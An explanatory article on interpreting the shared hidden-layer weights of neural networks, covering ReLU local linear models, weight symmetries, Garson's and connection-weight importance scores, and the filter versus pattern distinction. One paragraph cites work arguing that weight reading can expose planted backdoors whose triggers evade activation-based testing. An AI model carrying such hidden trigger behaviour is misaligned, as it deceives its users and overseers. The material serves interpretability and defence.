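# Reading the weights of a neural network's shared hidden layers to explain its predictions for a target

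## What a shared hidden layer is and why its weights are hard to read

A neural network is a function that computes one or more output numbers from a list of input numbers, with intermediate numbers along the way. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, or a few dozen facts about a loan applicant. The function contains many weights, each of which sets how strongly one number affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples well enough, and then the weights stay fixed.

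The intermediate numbers sit in hidden layers. Each position in a hidden layer is a unit, and its value on a given input is its activation. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and usually a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function (the nonlinearity). Large networks stack dozens of such layers, but one hidden layer is enough to show most of what makes their weights hard to read.

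Many neural networks perform several tasks at once. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to detect lane markings, detect objects and estimate how far away they are. In the most common design, the image passes through a stack of layers shared by all the tasks, called the encoder, and the encoder's output goes to a separate set of weights for each task, called a head. Sharing the encoder saves memory and time because the network computes the shared features once instead of once per task, and it can improve accuracy when the tasks carry complementary information. A classifier with a thousand classes has a similar structure, as does a language model that scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), because each computes all its scores from the same last hidden layer.

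Somebody who asks why the car's network put a cyclist at twelve metres is asking about one output, the target. The target can be a predicted quantity, a class, a next token, or the difference between two outputs. The encoder's weights are hard to read for a single target because training fitted them to all the tasks together, and they aren't labelled by task.

Some notation helps from here on. Let x be the input, W the table (matrix) of weights between input and hidden layer, with one row per hidden unit, s the nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately, and h the resulting list of activations. Then

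h = s(Wx)  and  y_t = v_t · h

where y_t is the value of target t and v_t is the list of its head weights, one per hidden unit. The dot means: multiply entry by entry, then add. W has no subscript t because all targets use the same W. The formulas leave out the biases, which move the point at which a unit responds but do not affect the argument.

### Two targets and two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Unit 1 receives the inputs with weights (2, 1), unit 2 with weights (1, −1). Head A weights the two units (1, 1), and head B weights them (1, −2). Suppose first that there is no nonlinearity, so that h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Then

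y_A = (2x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁

y_B = (2x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂

Target A depends only on the first input, and target B only on the second. But both heads use both hidden units, and no entry of W is zero, so a person looking only at W or only at the heads would guess that each target depends on both inputs. Multiplying the head weights v_t by W gives (3, 0) for A and (0, 3) for B. These are coefficients in the same sense as in linear regression. Raising x₁ by one raises y_A by three, whatever the inputs were. The second input does reach A, with strength +1 through unit 1 and −1 through unit 2, but the two contributions cancel.

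The most common nonlinearity, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we add it to this network, the sums at x = (2, 1) are still 5 and 1, and the predictions are still y_A = 6 and y_B = 3. At x = (1, 2) the sums are 4 and −1. ReLU sets the second to zero, so both predictions are 4, where the linear network gave 3 and 6. Near this input only unit 1 has any effect, and both heads weight it by 1, so both targets have the coefficients (2, 1). In the linear network, target A depended only on the first input and target B only on the second. Here they are the same function of both inputs, although the weights haven't changed.

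There are four possible combinations of on and off, and each has its own coefficients:

| Units that are on | Where this happens | Coefficients of A | Coefficients of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 1 only | 2x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 only | 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ > x₂ | (1, −1) | (−2, 2) |
| neither | 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

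*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) writes the network's output as a sum over all routes from input to output. ReLU multiplies a unit's summed input by a switch that is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so a route counts only when every unit along it is on. With one hidden layer, the coefficients of target t at input x are v_t D(x) W, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the switches. The linear network is the case where every switch is always 1. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) derive the same expression for any number of layers, with one switch matrix after each layer. The expression is exact, and a ReLU network is a finite set of linear models, each valid in its own flat-sided region of the input space.

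Even a small network can have many regions, each with its own linear model. One of Sudjianto and colleagues' networks, with two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer and four in the second, has 22 regions. They also trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on 9,871 consumer credit records, each with 35 input values, and kept a fifth of the records aside for testing. On the roughly 7,900 training records they found 7,423 different linear models, close to one per record. In 98.2% of the regions there was only a single record, or only records with the same outcome. A single linear model of the same data would have 35 coefficients and an intercept. Many of the local models may resemble each other, and Sudjianto and colleagues merge similar ones, but the result is a simplification of the network. The coefficients for a target are easy to compute at any one input, but no single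 set holds for all inputs unless the nonlinearity happens to have no effect.

Smooth nonlinearities have no sharp regions, so the coefficients change gradually from input to input instead of jumping. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) say that nonlinearities applied unit by unit, smooth or not, obscure how weights relate inputs to outputs. They note that earlier researchers therefore treated such layers as blocks they could not take apart. There is a separate dispute about whether a model needs fixed coefficients to be called "interpretable".

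### Weights, activations and attributions

People who look inside a network may examine its weights, its activations or attributions, which are different quantities. The weights W and v_t are the same for every input, but the activations change with the input. In the ReLU example, the activations are (5, 1) at x = (2, 1) and (4, 0) at x = (1, 2). An attribution is a share of one prediction that someone assigns to an input or a unit. The simplest way to calculate one is to multiply an activation by the weight that follows it. At x = (2, 1), unit 1 contributes 5 to target B and unit 2 contributes −2, which add up to the prediction of 3. At x = (1, 2), the contributions are 4 and 0.

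An attribution of this kind therefore has a part that changes with the input and a part that does not. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use the same split for language models, where the fixed part is the product of two weight vectors, one leading out of an earlier component and one into a later component. The fixed part gives the strength of a connection, but not whether the connection is ever used. Head B's weight of −2 on unit 2 is the largest head weight in magnitude in the example, but it makes no difference to any input where x₂ is at least as large as x₁. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that weights alone can mislead when a component responds to context, so they run the model to check the candidates they find from the weights before accepting them.

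Understanding a weight also requires understanding the two quantities it connects. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares weights to the instructions of a compiled program and activations to its memory. The instruction y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. In the example, the inputs and targets have names, but the hidden units do not. If the network is linear, the reader can skip the hidden units by multiplying through to v_t W. If it has a nonlinearity, the reader has to work out what unit 2 represents. In large networks, many units are polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. A proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more properties of the input than it has units, so that they overlap.

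### Different hidden weights, identical predictions

Suppose the reader has got past all this and wants to interpret W itself. In a linear network there is then a further problem, which is that W is not unique. Pick any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. Replace W by MW and every head v_t by v_t M⁻¹. The product becomes

(v_t M⁻¹)(MW) = v_t W

so every prediction for every target stays the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, begin their survey of such equivalences with this case.

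In the example, let the rows of M be the two heads, (1, 1) and (1, −2). Then the new hidden weights MW are (3, 0) for unit 1 and (0, 3) for unit 2, and the new heads are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Unit 1 now receives only the first input and serves only target A, while unit 2 receives only the second input and serves only B. The targets no longer share a hidden unit, yet no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the new network from the old one. Whether two targets share hidden units in a linear network therefore depends on which weights are chosen to represent the function. The function itself determines only the product v_t W for each target.

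ReLU removes most of this freedom. With ReLU added, the rewritten network gives 3 and 6 at x = (1, 2), where the original gives 4 and 4, so the two are no longer equivalent. ReLU eliminates the fixed coefficients, but it also makes the hidden weights more meaningful, because far fewer choices of them produce the same function.

Two ways to change the weights without changing the output always remain. One is to reorder the units within a layer, moving each unit's weights along with it. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) puts the number of equivalent orderings for a plain layered network at no less than the product of the factorials of the layer widths. The credit network above, with its four layers of 40 units, therefore has more than 10¹⁹¹ arrangements that compute the same function. Comparing "unit 17" in two separately trained networks is meaningless unless somebody has first matched up their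 units.

The weights can also be rescaled without changing any prediction. Multiplying the incoming weights of unit 2 by ten, to (10, −10), makes its ReLU output ten times as large, and dividing its head weights by ten, to 0.1 for A and −0.2 for B, cancels the change. The size of a single hidden weight therefore means almost nothing on its own, and ranking inputs by it would be a mistake. Rescaling does not change the product of the weights along a path from input to output (10 × −0.2 is the same as 1 × −2), and early importance scores use these products. Other nonlinearities allow different changes. With tanh, an S-shaped curve that is symmetric about zero, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit leaves the predictions the same.

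In the small example, only the order and scale of the hidden units can change without changing what the network computes. Zhao and colleagues report that Petzka and colleagues proved this in 2020 for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, provided no two units switch on and off along the same boundary. The units in the example have different boundaries, the lines 2x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂.

A deeper network's function fixes its weights, up to order and scale, only for some weight settings. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that a whole region of such settings exists whenever the input and every hidden layer have at least two units. The function of such a network can therefore vary in as many independent ways as the network has weights and biases, minus one for each hidden unit, because each unit's scale is redundant. (The example network,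 with biases added, has 12 constants and so 10 degrees of freedom.) But they also construct regions where the weights can change continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without affecting the output, even though no unit is superfluous. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Grigsby and colleagues (2023) in which networks free of such hidden redundancy became more common with width but less common with depth, which is discouraging because deep networks are the ones people most want to explain.

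The stronger, linear kind of freedom returns in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their attention layers, which move information between tokens, contain pairs of matrices that affect the output only through their product. Zhao and colleagues show that one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two without changing that product, so interpreting these layers requires reading the products rather than the individual matrices.

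### Why read the weights at all

Running the network and watching what its units do is simpler than reading its weights, and according to Pearce and colleagues, most current research takes this approach. They object that such research can identify which features are present in the activations but generally cannot explain how the weights produce them.

A second reason is that an activation exists only for an input that somebody supplied. Suppose an analyst tests the ReLU example on hundreds of inputs, all with x₁ > x₂ > 0. Every test gives the coefficients (3, 0) and (0, 3), so the analyst wrongly concludes that target A ignores the second input. More tests in the same range would not reveal the mistake, but reading the weights of unit 2 would, because the weights (1, −1) show that the unit switches off once x₂ reaches x₁.

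*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) bases the argument for reading weights on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a network and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A method that works from activations can detect a backdoor only if it is given the trigger or finds it by chance. The paper cites cryptographic constructions in which no efficient procedure can set off the backdoor from outside. Its own system for reading weights directly has so far worked only on transformers with about 2,000 weights.

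Olah gives the most general reason for reading the weights, which is that they are a finite list that governs what the network does on every input, including those nobody has tried. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input values, so nobody can examine more than a small fraction of them. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and Olah expects reading them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

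## 1986 to 2004: multiplying the weights on the paths from input to target

The networks of the 1980s were small enough for a researcher to draw every weight on a page and inspect it. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, did this with a network that answers questions about two families, one English and one Italian. Each family has twelve members, and the two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. A question consists of a person and one of twelve relationships, such as father, aunt or nephew, and the answer is whoever has that relationship to the person. The trees contain 104 such questions. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four.

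The input has one unit per person and one per relationship, and each question switches on one of each. The 24 person units feed a layer of six units, and the twelve relationship units feed another six. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds an output layer with one unit per person. All 24 targets therefore depend on the same six-unit description of the person in the question. When the question is about Colin, his input unit is 1 and every other person's is 0, so each of the six units receives only the weight on its connection from Colin's unit. Those six weights are the network's description of Colin, and a reader can look them up without running the network.

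Hinton drew the 24 weights into each of the six units as black and white rectangles, with the English people in one row and their Italian counterparts below. The weights into unit 1 separate the English from the Italians. Most of the other units do not encode nationality, so counterparts in the two trees have similar representations. Unit 2 separates the generations, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and unit 6 separates the branches of the family. The input contained none of this information, because it made any two people equally similar. None of the six units encodes sex, which Hinton found surprising at first. He explained that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), and one of the six relationship units predicts only that.

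To make the weights easier to read, Hinton shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. Without the shrinking, the network reached negligible error after 573 passes through the examples; the weights he drew come from 1,500 passes with it. He also noticed that shrinking can lead training to split one job between two units with nearly the same weights, which matters to anyone who reads a network unit by unit. This happens because shrinking amounts to a penalty on squared weights, and two half-sized copies of a unit incur a smaller penalty than one full-sized unit, since (0.5w)² + (0.5w)² is only half of w².

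The network answered all four test questions correctly after one training run and three of four after another, from different random starting weights. The structure in the weights therefore probably contributes to its answers, though Hinton did not switch off a unit to see which answers would get worse. He also interpreted only the encoder. His reading shows that unit 2 represents the generation, but three more sets of weights lie between unit 2 and the output for any particular aunt.

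The task also shows why one number per input and target would not have been enough. The input "Colin" should raise the output for Colin's mother when the question is about mothers but not when it is about sisters. Hinton points out that in each test question the person asked about is negatively correlated with the right answer, because they never appeared together in training. A method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have got these questions wrong.

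### How much two targets share

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, studied the output side of the hidden layer, where the heads are. He wanted to know why training a network with a single shared hidden layer on additional targets often makes it more accurate on the main one. One of his networks uses 30 facts known before hospital admission, such as age and pulse, to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana gave it 35 laboratory results as additional outputs. The network cannot use these results as inputs because doctors do not have them when they need the estimate, and nobody uses the extra outputs after training. The death rate among the patients ranked as low-risk was still 6 to 12% lower with the extra outputs than without them, depending on the size of the low-risk group, and the difference was statistically significant for three of the five group sizes.

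When Caruana shuffled the extra training values among the cases on this and two other problems, so that each patient got somebody else's laboratory results, the improvement disappeared. Training had evidently put some information about blood tests into the hidden weights, and anyone who reads those weights to explain the risk estimate has to account for that information.

To find out whether related targets use the same hidden units, Caruana invented a family of targets whose relatedness he could count. Each has the form "if A is greater than 1/2, then B, else C", where A, B and C are three different numbers out of six, all between 0 and 1. This gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 targets. He trained one network on all of them, with 60 input units (ten to encode each number), 64 hidden units and one output per target. He then measured how sensitive each output was to each hidden unit and computed the rank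 correlation between the sensitivities of pairs of outputs. A high correlation means that two targets rely on the same hidden units.

The correlation rose with the number of variables two targets had in common, and was higher still if they tested the same variable in the "if" part. For targets with no variable in common, it was slightly negative, so unrelated targets tended to use different units. Caruana also looked at other kinds of relatedness, and each was associated with more sharing of units. He limits the claim to these artificial functions.

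With one hidden layer, this measurement is close to reading the head weights. If sensitivity means the derivative of an output with respect to a hidden unit, it equals the head weight times a factor shared by all hidden units, so ranking the units by sensitivity ranks them by head weight. The limitation is the reverse of Hinton's, because the measurement can show that two targets both depend heavily on unit 17 but not what unit 17 computes.

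Two further experiments show that the hidden weights behind a target depend on the other targets in the network. Caruana constructed a target T that a network could learn in two ways, A or B, and a target T′ that it could learn in ways A or C. Networks trained on only one of the targets reached each of its two solutions equally often, but networks trained on both usually learned the shared solution, A, for both. He then changed T so that it always led to B. The networks now usually learned T′ by C, instead of splitting evenly between A and C, because training on T moved the hidden layer away from A. The explanation of a target in terms of hidden units can therefore change with the other targets in the network, even when the target and its training examples stay the same.

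### Garson's algorithm and connection weights

Users of small networks in ecology and hydrology wanted a more direct measure, a single number for each input's importance, like those they had always got from regression. Two methods became common, and both start from path products. If w_ji is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_tj is the head weight from unit j to target t, then the path product for this route is v_tj × w_ji.

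Garson published his algorithm in 1991. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, give it in four steps, which in the notation used here are:

1. Take the size of each path product: c_ij = |w_ji| × |v_tj|.
2. Within each hidden unit, turn the sizes into shares: r_ij = c_ij / (c_1j + c_2j + …), with one term per input.
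3. Add up each input's shares over all hidden units: S_i = r_i1 + r_i2 + …
4. Divide by the total, so that the scores of all inputs add up to 100%.

The connection-weight method, which Olden and Jackson used in 2002, has a single step. It adds up the path products with their signs:

C_ti = v_t1 w_1i + v_t2 w_2i + …

This is the i-th entry of v_t W. The method therefore returns the coefficients that the network would have if somebody deleted its nonlinearity.

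The two-target example shows how much the methods can differ. The connection weights are the coefficients of the linear network, (3, 0) for target A and (0, 3) for target B. Garson's algorithm divides unit 1 into shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and unit 2 into 1/2 and 1/2. The sums are 7/6 and 5/6, so the inputs score 58.3% and 41.7%. Both targets get these same scores, even though the first input has no effect on target B.

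The scores coincide because the head weight |v_tj| cancels in step 2. It appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, which leaves |w_ji| divided by the sum of the weight sizes into unit j. No later step uses the head weights, so in a network with a shared hidden layer, every target whose head weights are all nonzero receives the same scores. For a third target with head weights of 1 and 0.001, unit 2 would have almost no effect on the prediction but would count as much as unit 1 in the scores.

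The same cancellation occurs in the code for *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* in NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R. The documentation refers to a 1995 article by Goh for details of the method. The code stops with an error if the network has more than one output, so users never see two targets side by side with identical scores.

Other descriptions of Garson's method divide each head weight among the inputs in proportion to their weights into the unit. This amounts to multiplying the shares from step 2 by |v_tj| before adding them. Target A keeps its 58.3% and 41.7%, because its two head weights are equal, and target B now gets 55.6% and 44.4%. The scores now differ between targets, although the first input still comes out ahead for B. But this version has a fault of its own. Rescaling unit 2 by a factor of ten changes no prediction in a linear or ReLU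 network, and yet it changes the scores:

| Method | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Garson, head weights cancel | 58.3%, 41.7% | 58.3%, 41.7% |
| Garson, head weights kept | 58.3%, 41.7% | 55.6%, 44.4% |
| The same, after rescaling unit 2 | 65.2%, 34.8% | 63.9%, 36.1% |

The first two rows stay the same under rescaling. Rescaling changes the predictions of Hinton's network because its units are S-shaped, so the objection applies mainly to later networks with ReLU.

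Kingston and colleagues also reverse the division to score hidden units instead of inputs. For each input, they calculate the share of its path products that goes through each hidden unit. The head weights do not cancel in this version, so in the example unit 1 scores 58.3% for target A and 41.7% for target B. These scores are more informative about which parts of a shared layer a target uses than the original algorithm is about inputs, though they still ignore signs.

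### The simulation of 2004

By the early 2000s ecologists had several such methods. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, compared seven, including one based on weights and one based on partial derivatives of the output. They used real ecological data, for which nobody knows the true importance of each variable. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that a comparison on such data cannot show which method is accurate. They repeated the comparison on simulated data, with relationships they had set themselves, and checked how closely each method's ranking of the variables matched the true ranking.

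The connection weights method produced rankings with an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, which ecologists used most, came last. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the variables correctly, while the others found the first few important variables or none.

This is a bad result for Garson's algorithm, and the arithmetic above explains much of it, since the algorithm discards every sign and, in its cancelling form, the head weights too. How strongly the result supports connection weights depends on the simulated relationships. The abstract describes them as numeric and "defined (and consequently known)", but doesn't specify whether they were linear. If they were, a well-trained network would itself have been close to linear on these data, and v_t W would have been close to the true coefficients.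 Ordinary linear regression would then have produced the same ranking more simply. Only curved relationships, or ones in which the effect of one variable depends on another, would have tested the method on the problems for which people choose a neural network.

### Signs, cancellation and the nonlinearity

Kingston and colleagues describe how Garson's algorithm can overstate an input's importance because it uses absolute values. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should offset each other, but the algorithm adds their magnitudes. R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) offers a modified version of the algorithm that preserves the sign. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* lists the cancellation of opposite signs and the ability to handle several hidden layers as advantages of the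 connection-weight method.

Letting paths of opposite sign cancel is correct if both are active on the same input, but in a ReLU network they may be active on different inputs. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and head weights of 1. The first unit outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and the prediction is the absolute value of x. The connection weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so Olden's method gives the only input zero importance, although that input determines the prediction completely. Adding the absolute values of the path products would give 2. Discarding signs, as Garson's method does, is therefore less harmful for some networks than letting the products cancel.

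The general relation is easy to write down. If z_j is the summed input of hidden unit j and s′ is the slope of the nonlinearity, then a small change in input i changes the target at the rate

v_t1 s′(z_1) w_1i + v_t2 s′(z_2) w_2i + …

The connection-weight method is this formula with all the slopes set to the same constant. The slope of the S-shaped logistic function is 1/4 at zero and less than 1/100 at z = 5. If all hidden units stay in the steep middle of the curve, connection weights are roughly proportional to the true rates of change. If some units are saturated (on the flat parts of the curve), the method still counts their path products in full, although their actual effect is close to zero.

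The partial-derivative method in Gevrey and colleagues' comparison keeps the slopes and evaluates the derivative itself, but its answer varies from input to input. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) describes a method that does not read the weights. It randomizes one input at a time and measures how much the predictions deteriorate. Nonlinearity is no obstacle because the method only runs the network. But it cannot show how the hidden layer produces the effect, or what happens for inputs unlike those in the data.

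### Different scores after retraining

Caruana remarks that repeated training runs rarely produce identical networks, because training starts from random weights. These differences matter a good deal for importance scores if networks that predict equally well score the inputs differently, though they hardly matter to someone who only wants predictions.

Kingston and colleagues provide the most detailed test. They generated a time series in which each value equals 0.3 times the previous value, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus random noise, so the true relationship is linear. They trained a network with the last 15 values as inputs and five hidden units, then removed unnecessary inputs and hidden units using a variant of Olden and Jackson's randomization test. They repeatedly shuffled the target values so that there was nothing to learn,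 retrained the network, and recorded the connection weights. They kept an input only if its connection weight from the real data exceeded 95% of those from the shuffled data. They tested the hidden units in the same way, using their reversed version of Garson's algorithm.

After several rounds of pruning, the procedure had kept exactly the three right inputs and no hidden units. It did so both with backpropagation, which follows the error downhill from a single starting point, and with a broader search from many random points at once. The weights were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57 with backpropagation and 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 with the broader search. The two sets agree well, but a network without hidden units is a regression, or close to one, and has no paths through hidden units whose weights could be multiplied.

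An earlier stage of the pruning gives a different picture. After one round, the network still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. Its connection weights for the three real influences and for the two inputs with the largest scores were:

| Steps back | True coefficient | Three inputs, no hidden units | 15 inputs, two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
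| 9 | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 | 0 | not an input | 3.498 |
| 13 | 0 | not an input | 3.530 |

Yet the two networks had almost the same typical error, 0.544 for the small one and 0.542 for the large one, and their predictions nearly coincided on a plot. Kingston and colleagues conclude that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, and that this is visible in its weights but not in its error.

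That may be partly right. If the larger network really responded to two irrelevant inputs with a strength of 3.5, its predictions would have been far from the small network's. They were not, so the large path products must have had little effect on ordinary data, presumably because they ran through nearly saturated hidden units. In that case, the connection weights misdescribe both the network and the process that generated the data. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, since the two networks differ in their inputs and hidden units.

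Defenders of weight-based scores respond in two ways. The first is to train the network until it is close to the best possible fit, then use a randomization test to discard scores that could have arisen by chance. Kingston and colleagues say the approach depends on getting close to the best fit, because a network stuck in a poor solution has different weights. They add that no training algorithm can guarantee the best solution, and that many combinations of weights perform about equally well. The second response is to claim less. The NeuralNetTools documentation advises users to interpret connection weights only relative to one another within one model, and not to compare the values between models. This is prudent, but a score that holds only within one trained network can't tell a scientist whether rainfall matters for a river's flow unless several networks agree.

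### Weight contributions to a single prediction

Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, returned to the path products but explained one prediction at a time instead of seeking one score for all inputs. The method, NNexplainer, multiplies the input values by the weights, layer by layer, tracking each input separately. At each unit it also multiplies by what Oh calls the transformation rate, which is the unit's output divided by its summed input. Each input ends up with a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up to the prediction.

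With ReLU, the transformation rate is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, so NNexplainer computes the exact local coefficients v_t D(x) W and multiplies each by its input value. In the ReLU version of the two-target example, at x = (2, 1), the contributions are 6 and 0 for target A and 0 and 3 for target B. At x = (1, 2), they are 2 and 2 for both targets, which add up to the correct prediction of 4. The old objection about the nonlinearity therefore no longer applies to ReLU and its variants. For a logistic unit, however, the ratio of output to summed input becomes very large near zero. The output at zero is 0.5, so a summed input of 0.001 produces a transformation rate of about 500.

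Oh demonstrates the method on a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. The network takes 13 inputs, and its predictions are off by about 2,330 dollars on average. For one house, it predicts 29,060 dollars, and the inputs' contributions add up to that amount. NNexplainer assigns +71,670 dollars to the average number of rooms, −24,980 to the ratio of pupils to teachers, −13,050 to the age of the buildings, and −8,560 to the percentage of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status". Most of the other inputs contribute smaller amounts.

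The method also works for several targets with a shared hidden layer. For a three-class classifier, Oh leaves out the last step, which turns the scores into probabilities, and obtains a separate set of contributions for each class. In one case, the value of the input proline supports class 0 and counts against classes 1 and 2. Garson's algorithm could not separate the targets in this way.

Oh compares NNexplainer with two widely used methods that treat the network as a black box. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions for slightly altered copies of the input. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Both rely on random samples, so their results can vary between runs, whereas NNexplainer uses only the weights and the input and gives the same result every time. Oh considers this stability an advantage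 but notes that it lasts only as long as the network stays the same.

The methods can disagree even about the direction of an effect. For the house above, the percentage of lower-status residents raises the price by 2,140 dollars according to SHAP and lowers it by 8,560 according to NNexplainer. Both can be correct, because they measure from different starting points. SHAP uses the average prediction, 23,177 dollars. NNexplainer uses an input of zero, which is the lowest value in the data because Oh rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1. In NNexplainer, an input at its lowest value therefore always gets a contribution of zero, whatever its weights are. The contributions also leave no remainder for biases, so they must add up to the whole price, including the part common to every house. This may be why the rooms contribute more than twice what the house costs.

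Oh did not test the contributions on data for which the right answer was known, as Olden and colleagues had done for the earlier methods, but one of his experiments bears on their reliability. He trained a random forest (an average over many decision trees) on the same houses, then trained a second network to imitate the forest, which it did with a correlation of about 0.97. In this second network, the number of rooms now lowered the predicted price of the house above. Oh takes this as a sign that the forest and the first network predict by different rules. But it would be strange for the forest to have learned that more rooms lower the price, since in these data more rooms go with higher prices (the correlation is 0.695). It seems at least as likely that the two networks give similar predictions but divide them differently among the inputs, so that the common part of the price comes from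 the rooms in one network and from some other variable in the other. Retraining the first network from new random weights and comparing the contributions would help to decide between these explanations, but Oh does not report such a test.

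## 2014 to 2024: linear models as the standard of explanation, and encoders built to meet it

Garson's and Olden's scores were attempts to give a neural network the table of coefficients that comes with every linear regression. Those coefficients have exact meanings, but narrower ones than many readers assume. Between 2014 and 2024, some researchers examined what the coefficients mean, and others built networks that could produce similar tables.

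### What a linear coefficient means

In a linear model, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the coefficient w₁ is how much the prediction rises when x₁ rises by one and every other input stays the same. This holds for all inputs and fully describes what x₁ does in the model. But the coefficient can be misleading about whether x₁ is related to the target outside the model.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows this with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second picks up only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. The best predictor of the signal is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large as the first channel's because the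 model needs it to subtract the heartbeat.

An irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, a classifier has to distinguish two conditions. Channel 1 (x₁) averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 (x₂) averages zero in both. The best linear classifier gives channel 1 a weight of 1 and channel 2 a weight of 2. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated (the variances are 1.02 and 0.15, the covariance −0.30), so adding 2x₂ cancels much of the noise in x₁. This reduces the variance within each condition from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the averages as far apart as before. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone and 0.92 for the combination.

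Haufe and colleagues call a list of weights like these a filter, because it extracts the signal from the channels. What a neuroscientist usually wants is the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. They prove that a linear filter w has exactly one corresponding pattern a:

a = Σw / var(ŝ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and ŝ is the filter's output. Each entry of a is, up to a common factor, the covariance between one channel and the output. In the heartbeat example, if s has variance 1, d has variance D and the two are independent, the rows of Σ are (1 + D, D) and (D, D). Multiplying Σ by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), so the signal is in the first channel only. The second example also gives a multiple of (1, 0). A reader can interpret the weights directly only if the inputs are uncorrelated, which according to Haufe and colleagues hardly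 ever happens in brain data.

Neuroscientists now use the conversion routinely. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a model that predicts behaviour from brain connections, and explains why with a variant of the heartbeat example. In this variant, the noise enters the first variable with a minus sign, so both weights are +1 and neither their size nor their sign identifies the irrelevant variable. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses a version from a software toolbox, but keeps only the size of each entry because class labelling and correlations between sources can affect the sign.

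The conversion also shifts the explanation from the model to the data. For ordinary least squares, as Haufe and colleagues note, the pattern is the covariance of each channel with the target, which anyone can compute one channel at a time without fitting a model. The original weight of −1 correctly shows what the model does with x₂, since the predictions would get much worse if the heartbeat sensor failed.

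Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. It is independent of the target but improves the prediction in combination with other variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested a range of explanation methods on simulated data with suppressors and found that several, including LIME, failed to identify them as unimportant. The paper treats this as a flaw, which is fair only if a method is meant to find inputs related to the target rather than just to describe the model. It also argues more generally that many methods lack a theory of what their results mean. It acknowledges that the practical damage from suppressors is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

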